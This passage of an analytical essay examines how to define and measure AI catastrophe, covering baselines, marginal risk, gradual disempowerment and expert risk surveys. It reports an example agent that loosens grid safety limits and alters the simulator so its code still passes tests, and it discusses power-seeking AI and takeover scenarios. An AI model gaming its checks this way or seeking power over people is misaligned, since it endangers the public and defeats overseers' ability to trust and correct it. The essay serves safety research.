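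In one of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches. People assign a value of 0.9 to the arrangement in which both trains go straight. If only one train makes an unnecessary turn, the value is 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which train turns. If both turn, they crash, and the value is 0. The agent agrees with people about the first three arrangements but values the crash at 1.0. A test that allows disagreement about one arrangement in four would let this agent through, and a powerful enough version of the agent would crash the trains. With ten switches there are 1,024 arrangements, so the test could not allow disagreement about even one in 1,024.

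Cross and colleagues prove that such agents can pass various tests. They note that their results do not show how likely training is to produce one.

The railway also shows where a fixed cut-off works better. Suppose the value would average 0.8 without the agent, and orthogonal value is the plain average of the four arrangements, 0.5. An agent that sends one train on the slower turn, worth 0.4, has done worse than orthogonal value. Its degree is 1, the same as for an agent that causes the crash. A fixed cut-off of 0.1 would count only the crash as catastrophic. The Minecraft argument fails here because a world with four states contains nothing elaborate to lose.

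A fixed cut-off, however, does not account for what would have happened without the agent. If a world was heading for 0.05 and an agent raised it to 0.09, the agent would count as catastrophic under a cut-off of 0.1, even though it had made things better. The idea of a fixed cut-off is older than AI safety research. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, describes a definition by the philosopher Martin Peterson, under which an outcome is a catastrophe for somebody if they value it at or below a certain level.

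### What the earlier paper proves

Eight months before publishing this definition, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy used a similar one in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026) to prove results about agents whose objective rewards only outcomes. The upper reference point was the best that an agent could do without any information about the world or the designer's preferences. A robot run by an untrained neural network, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The lower point was the best that a fully capable agent could be expected to achieve while pursuing a goal unrelated to those preferences. They counted performance as catastrophic if it fell below a threshold between the two.

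They illustrate the danger with an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits, which raises the risk of a huge blackout, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer who noticed this could forbid it, but there are far too many such loopholes to list in advance.

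Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's preferences that a fixed objective must contain to keep a highly capable agent above the threshold. This minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes needed for a contingency plan. The plan needs more than one because any particular outcome may turn out to be impossible. For the software agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

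The theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. This is a strong assumption, because somebody who dislikes one blackout will presumably dislike the next. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. The authors argue that the requirement is still enormous if similar outcomes are about equally hard to bring about. Both theorems concern objectives fixed in advance, and the authors hope an agent that keeps learning what people want could do better.

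They also prove what they call "Goldilocks' Law": however little information the designer provides, some combination of an objective and a limit on the agent's capabilities will give a better result than the upper reference point. This result compares the agent with a harmless starting point, so it can't be stated using only the distance from the best case.

They later dropped the lower reference point because it depended on a guess about what a capable agent with an arbitrary goal would do. Orthogonal value does not involve an agent.

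### Choosing what to compare with

Baseline value depends on what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. Researchers who train agents to avoid side effects have tried several similar baselines. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows how each can go wrong when a penalty depends on it.

One option is to compare the world with its state when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a dish of sushi travelling along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for irreversible changes takes the dish off the belt. Another option is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. In their second example, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without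 the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and by taking later effects into account.

The vase problem does not apply to the definition by Marklund and colleagues, because they use the comparison to judge an agent, not to train it. They also count only losses of value, so saving a vase can never make a score worse. The starting state would be a poor baseline for a different reason. It is worth 4.1 in the grid, so an agent that scored 5 would look helpful, even though it had destroyed about 36% of their baseline value of 7.8.

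The harder problem is that rival companies may deploy their own agents, so "no agent" could mean that only this agent is missing or that nobody deploys one. Philosophers have met the same difficulty in defining harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake. Rebels nearby were about to kill all the refugees, so a comparison with what would otherwise have happened shows no loss. Yet the drone plainly harmed the people it killed. Beckers and colleagues measure harm against a default level of well-being and accept that people will disagree about the right default. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) also compares the result with a chosen default action or policy.

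A numerical example shows how much the definition depends on the rivals. Suppose an intact world is worth 100, and both a ruined world and orthogonal value are worth 0. A company's agent has an 80% chance of ruining the world.

| What the rivals do | Baseline value | Value with the agent | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals | 100 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Two rivals deploy equally dangerous agents in any case | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
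| One rival deploys an identical agent only if the company holds back | 20 | 20 | 0 |

In the second row, each agent has an independent 80% chance of ruining the world. The company's agent now destroys 3.2 units of value instead of 80, but the degree stays the same because the gap has shrunk in proportion. In the third row, the company can truthfully say that its agent made no difference, and the definition gives the same result. But if "no agent" means that nobody deploys one, the baseline value in the third row is 100 and the degree is again 0.8.

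AI companies already make such comparisons when they assess "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some starting point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they variously compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. According to GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their safety frameworks that they consider risk relative to competitors. GovAI points out that a company might then weaken its safeguards because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if the starting point includes the riskiest models already available, each new model may seem to add little risk.

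An online post titled *marginal risk is bs* argues that this excuses very little, because there are only three to ten leading developers and one developer's share should therefore be at least a tenth of the total risk. A commenter disagrees, using a case much like the second row. There the total risk is 99.2%, and it would still be 96% if any one of the three developers were absent.

### Averages and other people

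Because performance is an average, an agent can perform well despite a small chance of ruin. An agent with a 99% chance of achieving a value of 10 and a 1% chance of 0 has an expected value of 9.9. This is above the grid's baseline value of 7.8, so the agent is not catastrophic to any degree. If the chance of ruin rose to 21%, the expected value would be 7.9, still above the baseline. The agent would reach the cut-off for η = 0.5 only when the chance of ruin was 61%.

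Any definition based on expected value has this result. Stefánsson explains that someone who maximises expected utility gives a catastrophe no weight beyond its effect on the average. He contrasts this with a definition by Ralph Keeney, which treats a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths as more catastrophic than one certain death, although the expected number of deaths is the same. Anyone adapting the formal definition for safety decisions could apply the formula to each possible future separately and report that the first agent has a 1% chance of a loss of degree 1, but they would then have to decide how large a chance is too large.

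The definition also counts only what the designer wants. Suppose a second Minecraft player has built a town next door, which the designer doesn't care about, and the agent tears it down for stone. The designer's city grows faster, so the agent has done better than baseline, although the neighbour has lost everything. Using the neighbour's preferences in the formula instead would give a degree close to 1. But the formula can't combine the two scores, and people disagree about what has value and whose losses matter.

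### Past benefits and the whole future

If the designer cared about human survival, an agent that killed everyone would qualify as catastrophic under both this definition and Greaves's criterion, which covers humanity's whole expected future. The two give different results when an agent prevents a much better future. Suppose that humanity's future would be worth 100 without any AI, and that there is an even chance that safe AI will later make it worth 1,000, so the expected value is 550. An agent now takes control and permanently holds the world at 100.

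If baseline value means the expected value of a world without this agent only, it is 550, and the agent destroys about 82% of it, a degree of 0.82. That is an existential catastrophe if the threshold α is 50%, but not if it is 90%. If baseline value means a world without any AI, the agent has caused no loss.

Timing can also make the two definitions disagree. With the grid's discount, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a percent as much as one now. An agent that did no harm for 50 steps and then reduced all further rewards to zero would lose about 0.05 out of 7.8, which is a degree of less than 0.01. A designer who cares about the distant future would need a much weaker discount.

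In a small setting, the definition can give a high degree to a loss that matters little to the world. If an agent wipes out all of a company's software, and only the company's preferences count, the degree may be close to 1. The company may go bankrupt, but humanity's prospects barely change.

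## Why lost value is hard to judge in practice

Suppose in 2070 a panel has to decide whether an existential catastrophe has occurred. AI systems run almost every company, ministry and court. Nine billion people live in good health on payments that governments fund by taxing AI firms. Countries still hold elections, but no government has overruled an AI system on an important question in fifteen years. Few people have children. The number of digital minds grows every year, although nobody is sure whether they feel anything.

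To apply a definition based on value, the panel has to put a value on both this world and the future it replaced, since there is no death toll to count.

### Disagreement about value

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. On a person-affecting view, roughly, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who are never born lose nothing. A suffering-focused view gives far more weight to reducing suffering than to increasing happiness.

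Greaves explains that premature extinction is enormously bad on the total view, but that this is less clear on a person-affecting view and less likely on a strongly suffering-focused one. Some writers think that early extinction would be a good thing even on the total view, because of what people do to other animals. Simple versions of the three views give these verdicts on outcomes in which every human dies painlessly:

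| What follows | Total view | Person-affecting view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nearly the whole future lost | A loss only to the people who die | Possibly no loss |
| Machines with good lives | Little or no loss, if there are enough of them | A loss only to the people who die | Depends on how much the machines suffer |
| Machines that feel nothing | Nearly the whole future lost | A loss only to the people who die | Possibly no loss |
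| Machines that suffer terribly | Worse than extinction | A loss to the people who die, and arguably to the machines | Far worse than extinction |

In 2070, nine billion people live in comfort, so a panel member with a person-affecting view may find no loss unless having no influence makes those people's lives worse. A member who holds the total view counts the children who were never born and all the descendants they would have had, and needs to know whether the digital minds have good lives. A suffering-focused member mainly wants to know whether those minds are in pain.

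The disagreement also affects outcomes in which nobody dies, because Greaves's threshold α is a fraction of the value lost in extinction. Suppose a panel member expects more suffering than happiness and values the future at −50, with extinction at 0. The loss from extinction is then −50, so at α = 90% an event qualifies as an existential catastrophe if its loss is greater than −45. An event that improved the future from −50 to −10 would have a loss of −40, so the formula would count a great improvement as an existential catastrophe.

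On a person-affecting view, the total against which losses are measured is too small. If only the people now alive matter, a war that kills 95% of them destroys about 95% as much value as extinction would. The war meets the definition at α = 90% even if the survivors' descendants rebuild everything, unless the definition separately requires the loss to be permanent.

Greaves accepts that people with such views would need a different standard, but does not say which. Somebody who thinks extinction would be good for animals, for example, could measure losses by the value of human lives alone. She also expects these people to find the concept useful, because they will probably agree about some of the other outcomes on her list, such as a permanent totalitarian regime. Anyone writing a definition can therefore start from outcomes that are terrible on most views. The world of 2070 is harder to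 judge, and the panel would have to say which view it was assuming.

### AI successors

Whether the digital minds make up for the missing children depends partly on who counts as humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki define human extinction as having no living members of *Homo sapiens* left, whatever comes next. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, uses "extinction" only when no morally valuable successor replaces humanity.

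Ord uses "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that people create. Convergence Analysis reports that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons. Greaves thinks intelligence and sentience make humans special. A machine civilisation that reasoned carefully about right and wrong but felt nothing would be part of humanity in Ord's sense, but would have only one of Greaves's two traits.

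She would still not automatically call such a replacement a catastrophe. In a footnote, she points out that an AI without feelings might create many other beings with good lives. The panel would then have to judge both the successors and everything they would create.

Those beings might not have good lives. Grey and Segerie describe a future in which trillions of artificial minds perform computational work under terrible conditions. Forethought considers a less extreme case, in which people own digital beings as they now own software. Even if the beings did not suffer, their lives might be much worse than they could have been. Giving them full rights also carries a risk, because if digital beings could vote and multiplied faster than people, they would soon control most of society. Anyone who thinks human values are distinctively important might see that as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

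Successors might also have no connection with humanity, such as another intelligent species that evolves on Earth after human extinction. Convergence Analysis would still call the extinction an existential catastrophe, because the definition concerns what humanity and its descendants could have achieved. An existential catastrophe might therefore, in theory, not be very bad for the universe as a whole. In its post, Convergence Analysis accepts this as a strange result with little practical importance.

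### How large is a large fraction?

Even a panel that agreed about what is good would have to decide how much of it the world must lose for an outcome to count as catastrophic. In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most of the value within humanity's reach may lie in a narrow range of extremely good futures. They compare futures with a "best feasible" future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least 50% of that future's value, and a "eutopia" if it has at least 90%. On their scale, extinction is worth 0, and a future is worth half as much as the best feasible one if it is as good as a coin toss between that one and extinction.

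Forethought tests this standard on a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people are alive at any time, free to do almost anything that does not harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, this society would achieve almost none of the value of the best feasible future, even though most people would call it a triumph. Forethought estimates that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of that value.

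A single moral mistake could also destroy most of the value. The essay points out that, on many moral views, the present world already contains such a mistake. Opponents of abortion count over 70 million deaths a year, and people who care about animals count tens of billions of miserable lives on farms.

In an illustrative model, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. These factors might include the treatment of digital beings and the balance between happiness and suffering. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A best feasible future is worth about 0.48, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, about 7% of the best feasible value. Only about 1.5% of futures reach half the value of the best.

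If a definition measures losses from the best feasible future, then nearly every future is a catastrophe, and the common-sense utopia belongs in the same class as extinction. Greaves partly avoids this by measuring losses from expected value. If the future turns out as people expected, no value is lost. But an unlikely future can account for most of the expected value if it is good enough. In an earlier example, humanity had a 1% chance of a future worth 1,000 and otherwise one worth 100. If the better future is worth 100,000, the expected value is 1,099, and ruling that future out destroys 91% of the expected value, compared with 8% in the earlier example. The event would be an existential catastrophe at α = 90%, although everyone might go on to live well.

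Such an event could look ordinary. Forethought gives the example of early rules for claiming resources in space. If the resources go to whoever arrives first, a tiny number of people may end up controlling nearly everything.

One way to resist this conclusion is to deny that each extra unit of resources adds the same value. On a "bounded" view, value approaches a ceiling, and a fairly small civilisation might get close to it. This view has some intuitive appeal, because if value is proportional to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

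Moorhouse and MacAskill find, however, that most bounded views are also demanding. If good and bad things have separate ceilings, a future may fall short of "mostly great" when as little as one part in 10^22 of its resources goes to something bad. Great futures are easy to reach only if the ceiling is fairly low and applies to the total difference humanity makes, after subtracting the bad from the good. They think such views have serious problems. A panel member may reasonably answer that the alternatives' verdict on the common-sense utopia is a serious problem for them.

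Another reply is that people may be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. If people likewise aim for the best futures, most futures may not fall short.

Measuring futures as fractions of the best one can mislead. A reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one sounds barren but may be a wonderful place to live. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model with factors between 0 and 1 leaves out futures of negative value, which people could easily bring about. With those included, the common-sense utopia no longer looks much like a disaster.

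A definition could account for this by adding a second test. Besides destroying a large fraction of expected value, the outcome would have to either leave nobody alive or be bad for those who live in it. The common-sense utopia would then no longer count as a catastrophe, and neither would the world of 2070 if its inhabitants, human and digital, have good lives. The test would therefore exclude the comfortable form of disempowerment, which many people who study AI want to include.

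### Losses without a date

If the panel finds a catastrophe, it still has to say when it happened. Ord uses "catastrophe" in the usual sense of a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, 2024) quotes him as an example of the conventional picture, in which an extremely capable AI system abruptly kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. She contrasts this "decisive" risk with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

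Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals can break into household devices, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust each other drift into war. A healthier world might have recovered from the same blackout. She answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that they were far less connected than the modern world. A crisis in one region can now quickly spread to all the others, she argues, as COVID-19 showed.

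The blackout has a date, but most of the expected value may have been lost earlier. This would be the case if society had already become so fragile that some shock was bound to destroy it. Kasirzadeh writes of "critical thresholds" but does not set any, though she suggests that risk assessments, historical precedents, expert opinion and continuous monitoring could help to locate them.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without a triggering event. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people steer economies, states and cultures deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also have influence simply because these systems depend on them. They think this second kind of influence is easier to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

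About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies make what people want largely because people earn money by working and spend it. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and human demand has less effect on what companies produce.

States depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as police officers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders, and governments have to worry about revolts. Automated security forces would weaken both checks.

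Culture has had a similar limit, because ideas that destroyed the communities that held them tended to die out too. Once AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could do far more harm to people and still survive.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another only moves the problem from one to the other. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Citizens who once funded the state would then depend on it, which would give the government economic influence over them and take away theirs. Companies that profit from automation could also use their money to shape laws and public opinion. In the end, people might be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, although no one had planned it.

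An outcome-based definition covers this case but does not determine when the catastrophe happened. Suppose that from 2030, each year of further delegation destroys 5% of the remaining expected value, and that extinction is worth 0. No single year comes close to qualifying as a catastrophe. By 2044 more than half of the original value is gone, and when the panel meets in 2070 the loss is 87%, so the process as a whole qualifies at α = 50% but not at α = 90%.

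The panel's verdict depends heavily on what it treats as one event. If it decides that the process began in 2040, the loss passes 50% in 2054 instead of 2044. If it judges each decade separately, it never finds a catastrophe, because each decade's loss is only about 40% of the value left at its start.

Ord's point of no return would be a more natural place to draw the line. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which institutions can no longer rebuild human expertise by normal means because it would cost too much compared with relying on AI. But the threshold shifts with the speed of AI progress, how much institutions have delegated, and where they have lost human skills, and the paper leaves the task of locating it to future research.

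Kulveit and colleagues suggest things to measure, such as the share of economic output that AI produces, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. They admit that there are often no outside reference points for how well a system serves people, and they list the tipping points among the open questions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may cede their authority before anyone detects the change, and calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

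Data on individual users cannot fill this gap, because even if a million people let a chatbot make their decisions, they may still be able to stop. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies patterns of disempowerment in people's use of chatbots, but describes the disempowerment in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive.

### Doubts about the gradual scenario

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes matters worse. People who feel that they are losing a freedom often fight to get it back, and the paper expects protest, regulation and perhaps violent conflict to push events onto many different paths, though it grants that some may end in disempowerment. It also says that a gradual scenario could run for an extended period before a sudden revolt interrupts it. The chance of a reversal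 could therefore remain substantial for a long time, and fifteen quiet years may give the panel only weak evidence that this chance has gone.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online post, makes a different objection. If AI systems are aligned, meaning they do what people want, their profits will go to human owners. Even if AI systems earned money of their own, people could tax it at more than 50%. The post therefore expects a few people to end up with wealth and power, rather than humans losing them altogether. The few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them before they lost control. The post's guess is that universal disempowerment with aligned AI is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

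Kulveit and colleagues' argument about dependence on the state applies to the tax proposal, but it does not show that the people who run the state would also lose power. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, speaking for the paper's authors, replies that good advice may not be enough. Several states in an arms race might each have a perfectly loyal AI diplomat and still fail to reach an agreement. The commenter is not certain, and thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

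The post also questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss at all, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might run the world better on their behalf. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* likewise holds that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. On this view, the panel should ask whether people in 2070 get what they want, and whether they would still get it if their wants changed. If people never overrule the AI systems, it could be because they lack the power to or because they have no reason to.

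The post adds that a slow risk gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. That is a reason to expect fewer such catastrophes, but it does not help the panel recognise one.

### Proving that a loss is permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of human influence as existential only if it is permanent and people no longer have a realistic means of reversing it. Delegation alone does not show that a loss is existential, because people may still have the right to decide, other systems to turn to, and institutions that could change the arrangement.

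The panel could test whether people had permanently lost power by having a government try to overrule an AI system. Success would show that people still had some power. If the attempt failed, a later one might still succeed, so no observation in 2070 could prove that the loss was permanent. Under a definition based on the value people actually lose, the panel could therefore never give a final "yes" while anyone was still alive.

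A court or regulator would face the same difficulty, and might not be in a position to rule. There would be no judges after extinction, and under a permanent dictatorship they would probably work for the regime. In a gradual scenario, the courts themselves may have changed. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems could one day write laws and make judicial decisions.

Under a definition based on expected value, the court would have to rule on a probability instead. In the earlier example, the dictatorship qualified at α = 90% only if the chance of escape was below about 5%. One expert might estimate 3% and another 8%, and there are no past world governments to check their estimates against. Even agreement among experts might not help, since the evidence can mislead most people, as it did in the secret lock-in.

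The natural reply is that people can use the concept to set priorities without having to settle whether a particular event qualifies. Greaves notes that even if only the actual loss makes an event an existential catastrophe, existential *risk* depends on what is likely beforehand. If a certain kind of takeover would probably destroy most of the future's value, making it less likely reduces existential risk, whether or not anyone could later prove that the loss was permanent. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* similarly defends reducing existential risk as a useful rule of thumb, even if it is not always the best aim.

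This is a good answer for somebody choosing research projects or deciding how to spend a charity's money, because they have to compare probabilities anyway and can change course when the evidence changes. But it does not remove the disagreement about value, which affects priorities as much as verdicts. Forethought gives the example of a future in which humanity has an 80% chance of survival and, if it survives, can expect 10% of the best feasible value, so the expected value is 8% of the best. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%. Somebody who thinks that most comfortable futures are already close to the best would instead rank survival first.

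The reply also fails when a catastrophe has to trigger something, such as a fine, an insurance payment or the scoring of a forecast. Institutions that want to act on slow risks can instead impose duties when earlier, more visible changes occur. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one part of society and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. A legislature could also use one of Kulveit and colleagues' measures and require a public review once AI systems made more than half of the investment decisions at large companies. That threshold would be arbitrary, but an auditor could check whether it had been crossed.

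## How forecasters replace lost value with measurable events

A single event can't show whether a forecast of 20% was good, so researchers score many forecasts against what happened. Before they can calculate a score, a judge must decide whether the event happened. Under a common rule, the Brier score, researchers count the result as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtract the forecast probability, and square the difference. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not.

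In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Nobody can check their forecasts of extinction by 2100 yet, and no one would be alive to check them if humanity died out.

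Forecasters therefore usually ask about events that a judge could observe and that might accompany a loss of value, such as mass death, great damage or AI systems escaping human control. They rarely ask how much value the world will lose. But most of the future's value can survive any of these events, and it can also be lost without mass death or great damage.

### From a trillion dollars to existential catastrophe

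In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, moves from a measurable event to lost value in explicit steps. He examines the worry that AI systems with faulty objectives will seek power over people, because power helps with almost any objective. He assigns each of six premises a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied. The last column of the table below shows the product after each premise.

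| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
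| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in high-impact ways, causing, say, over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises.

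The first three premises concern what people will be able and willing to build. Carlsmith is unsure of the second mainly because specialised systems without plans of their own might do most of the work. He finds the third hard to judge. Testing should expose many dangerous systems, but a company might still deploy one because it is very profitable, because rivals are less careful, or because the system hides its aims.

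Premise 4 is the only premise with a measurable dollar threshold, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith puts the cost of Katrina at about $160 billion and that of the Chernobyl disaster at about $770 billion, both in 2021 dollars. The threshold applies to the total damage from all the misbehaving systems, so no single incident has to be that large. It excludes damage by people who use AI as a weapon.

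Premise 5 replaces the dollar threshold with a loss of power. Carlsmith gives this step a probability of only 40% because governments and companies might respond to a trillion dollars of damage with recalls, new laws or international bans. He also notes that an AI system could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. Damage is therefore a poor guide to whether people lose power, because the world might recover after losing $1 trillion and people might lose power while the economy grows.

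Only premise 6 requires a judgement about value. Carlsmith allows a 5% chance that losing power would not be a catastrophe, since the AI systems might create a good future, and says he hasn't thought about this premise very much. He is concerned about people losing power unintentionally, and thinks that choosing to share it with AI systems might turn out to be right. A reader who gave premise 6 a 50% probability and kept his other estimates would put the total at 2.7%.

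Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because many readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. He also warns that the premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. A judge in 2070 could add up the damage for premise 4, although people might dispute its cause. Premise 5 requires a permanent loss, which no observation in 2070 could prove. People could still disagree about premise 6 even if they agreed on every fact.

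On these figures, only 38% of the futures that pass $1 trillion end in existential catastrophe. Using the trillion-dollar event as a stand-in for existential catastrophe would therefore give 13.5% instead of 5.1%. The totals are rough. Carlsmith's result ranges from about 1% to about 40% with low and high estimates for the premises.

### Asking about value directly

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions about value itself to roughly 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports their answers and includes a long discussion of them.

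In both questions, Bensinger asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". When the stated cause was too little technical research on AI safety, the median answer was 20% and the mean 30%. When it was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended", they were 30% and 40%. The same people answered both questions, so this difference comes from the wording.

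The respondents did not all interpret the questions the same way. One who answered 20% to both was unsure whether "drastically less" included a wonderful future that could have been far better, and would have answered higher if it did and lower if it did not. Another gave 50% for AI systems failing to do what people wanted, but suggested about 15% on a narrower reading.

Bensinger later said he meant a large relative loss. In his view, losing one galaxy would not be an existential catastrophe, but losing 10% of all reachable galaxies clearly would be. Greaves uses α for the fraction of expected value that an event must destroy to count as an existential catastrophe, and she considers values of 50% and 90%. Bensinger's example implies an α of 10% or less, so a respondent with Greaves's thresholds in mind would have been forecasting a much rarer event.

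*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reports a similar survey, sent to 135 researchers in August 2020 and answered by 75. It used Bostrom's definition, which is based on lost potential, and counted a catastrophe as due to AI if people could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes misuse, so the question covered more causes than Bensinger's, yet the estimates were much lower, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%.

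Part of the gap comes from who answered. Among respondents who named an employer, 19% of those in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 2% in the other survey. The MIRI staff gave a median of 70% for AI systems failing to do what people wanted. Excluding them and the people who named no employer lowers Bensinger's mean from 40% to 28%, much closer to the other survey's 23%. But it lowers his median only from 30% to 26%, still far above the other survey's 10%.

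The answer format may explain some of the remaining difference between the surveys. Bensinger let people write any number, while Clarke and colleagues offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. The two surveys also went to different organisations, so nobody can separate these effects with confidence.

The effect of a deadline is clearer, because Clarke and colleagues asked the same people about two periods. The median was 10% with no time limit and 5% for the next 50 years.

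### Mass death and a worse future

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published separate probabilities for several outcomes that people often call "doom". According to *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, he gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years.

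The two figures fit together as follows:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover in which most humans die | 11% |
| AI takeover in which most humans survive | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 9% |
| The future is irreversibly worse in some other way | 15% |
| **Total** | **46%** |

A question about mass death would miss 26 of Christiano's 46 percentage points, more than half of what he was worried about. He gave all the numbers on one occasion, so the gap between 20% and 46% comes entirely from how the outcome is defined.

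A measure based on mass death can also count too many cases. Christiano explained that "most" meant more than half, which could leave billions of people able to rebuild. He included the 9% in the larger total because he assumed that deaths on this scale without a takeover would be about as likely as extinction. He admitted that this was imprecise. He also warned that he might answer the same question with 33% one day and 66% another.

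### Joining extinction to disempowerment

In late 2023, the research project AI Impacts ran a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (journal version: *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). The survey's best-known question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was about 16%.

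Other respondents received different versions of the question. In one, the cause was human inability to control future AI systems, and the median answer was 10% and the mean about 19%. In another, which added a 100-year limit to the original wording, the median was again 5%.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the version about control should not receive a higher probability. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the wording is a more likely explanation for the higher answers than differences between the respondents. The doubled median overstates the effect, because many people answer in round numbers and the next common answer above 5% is 10%. The means differ by only about a fifth.

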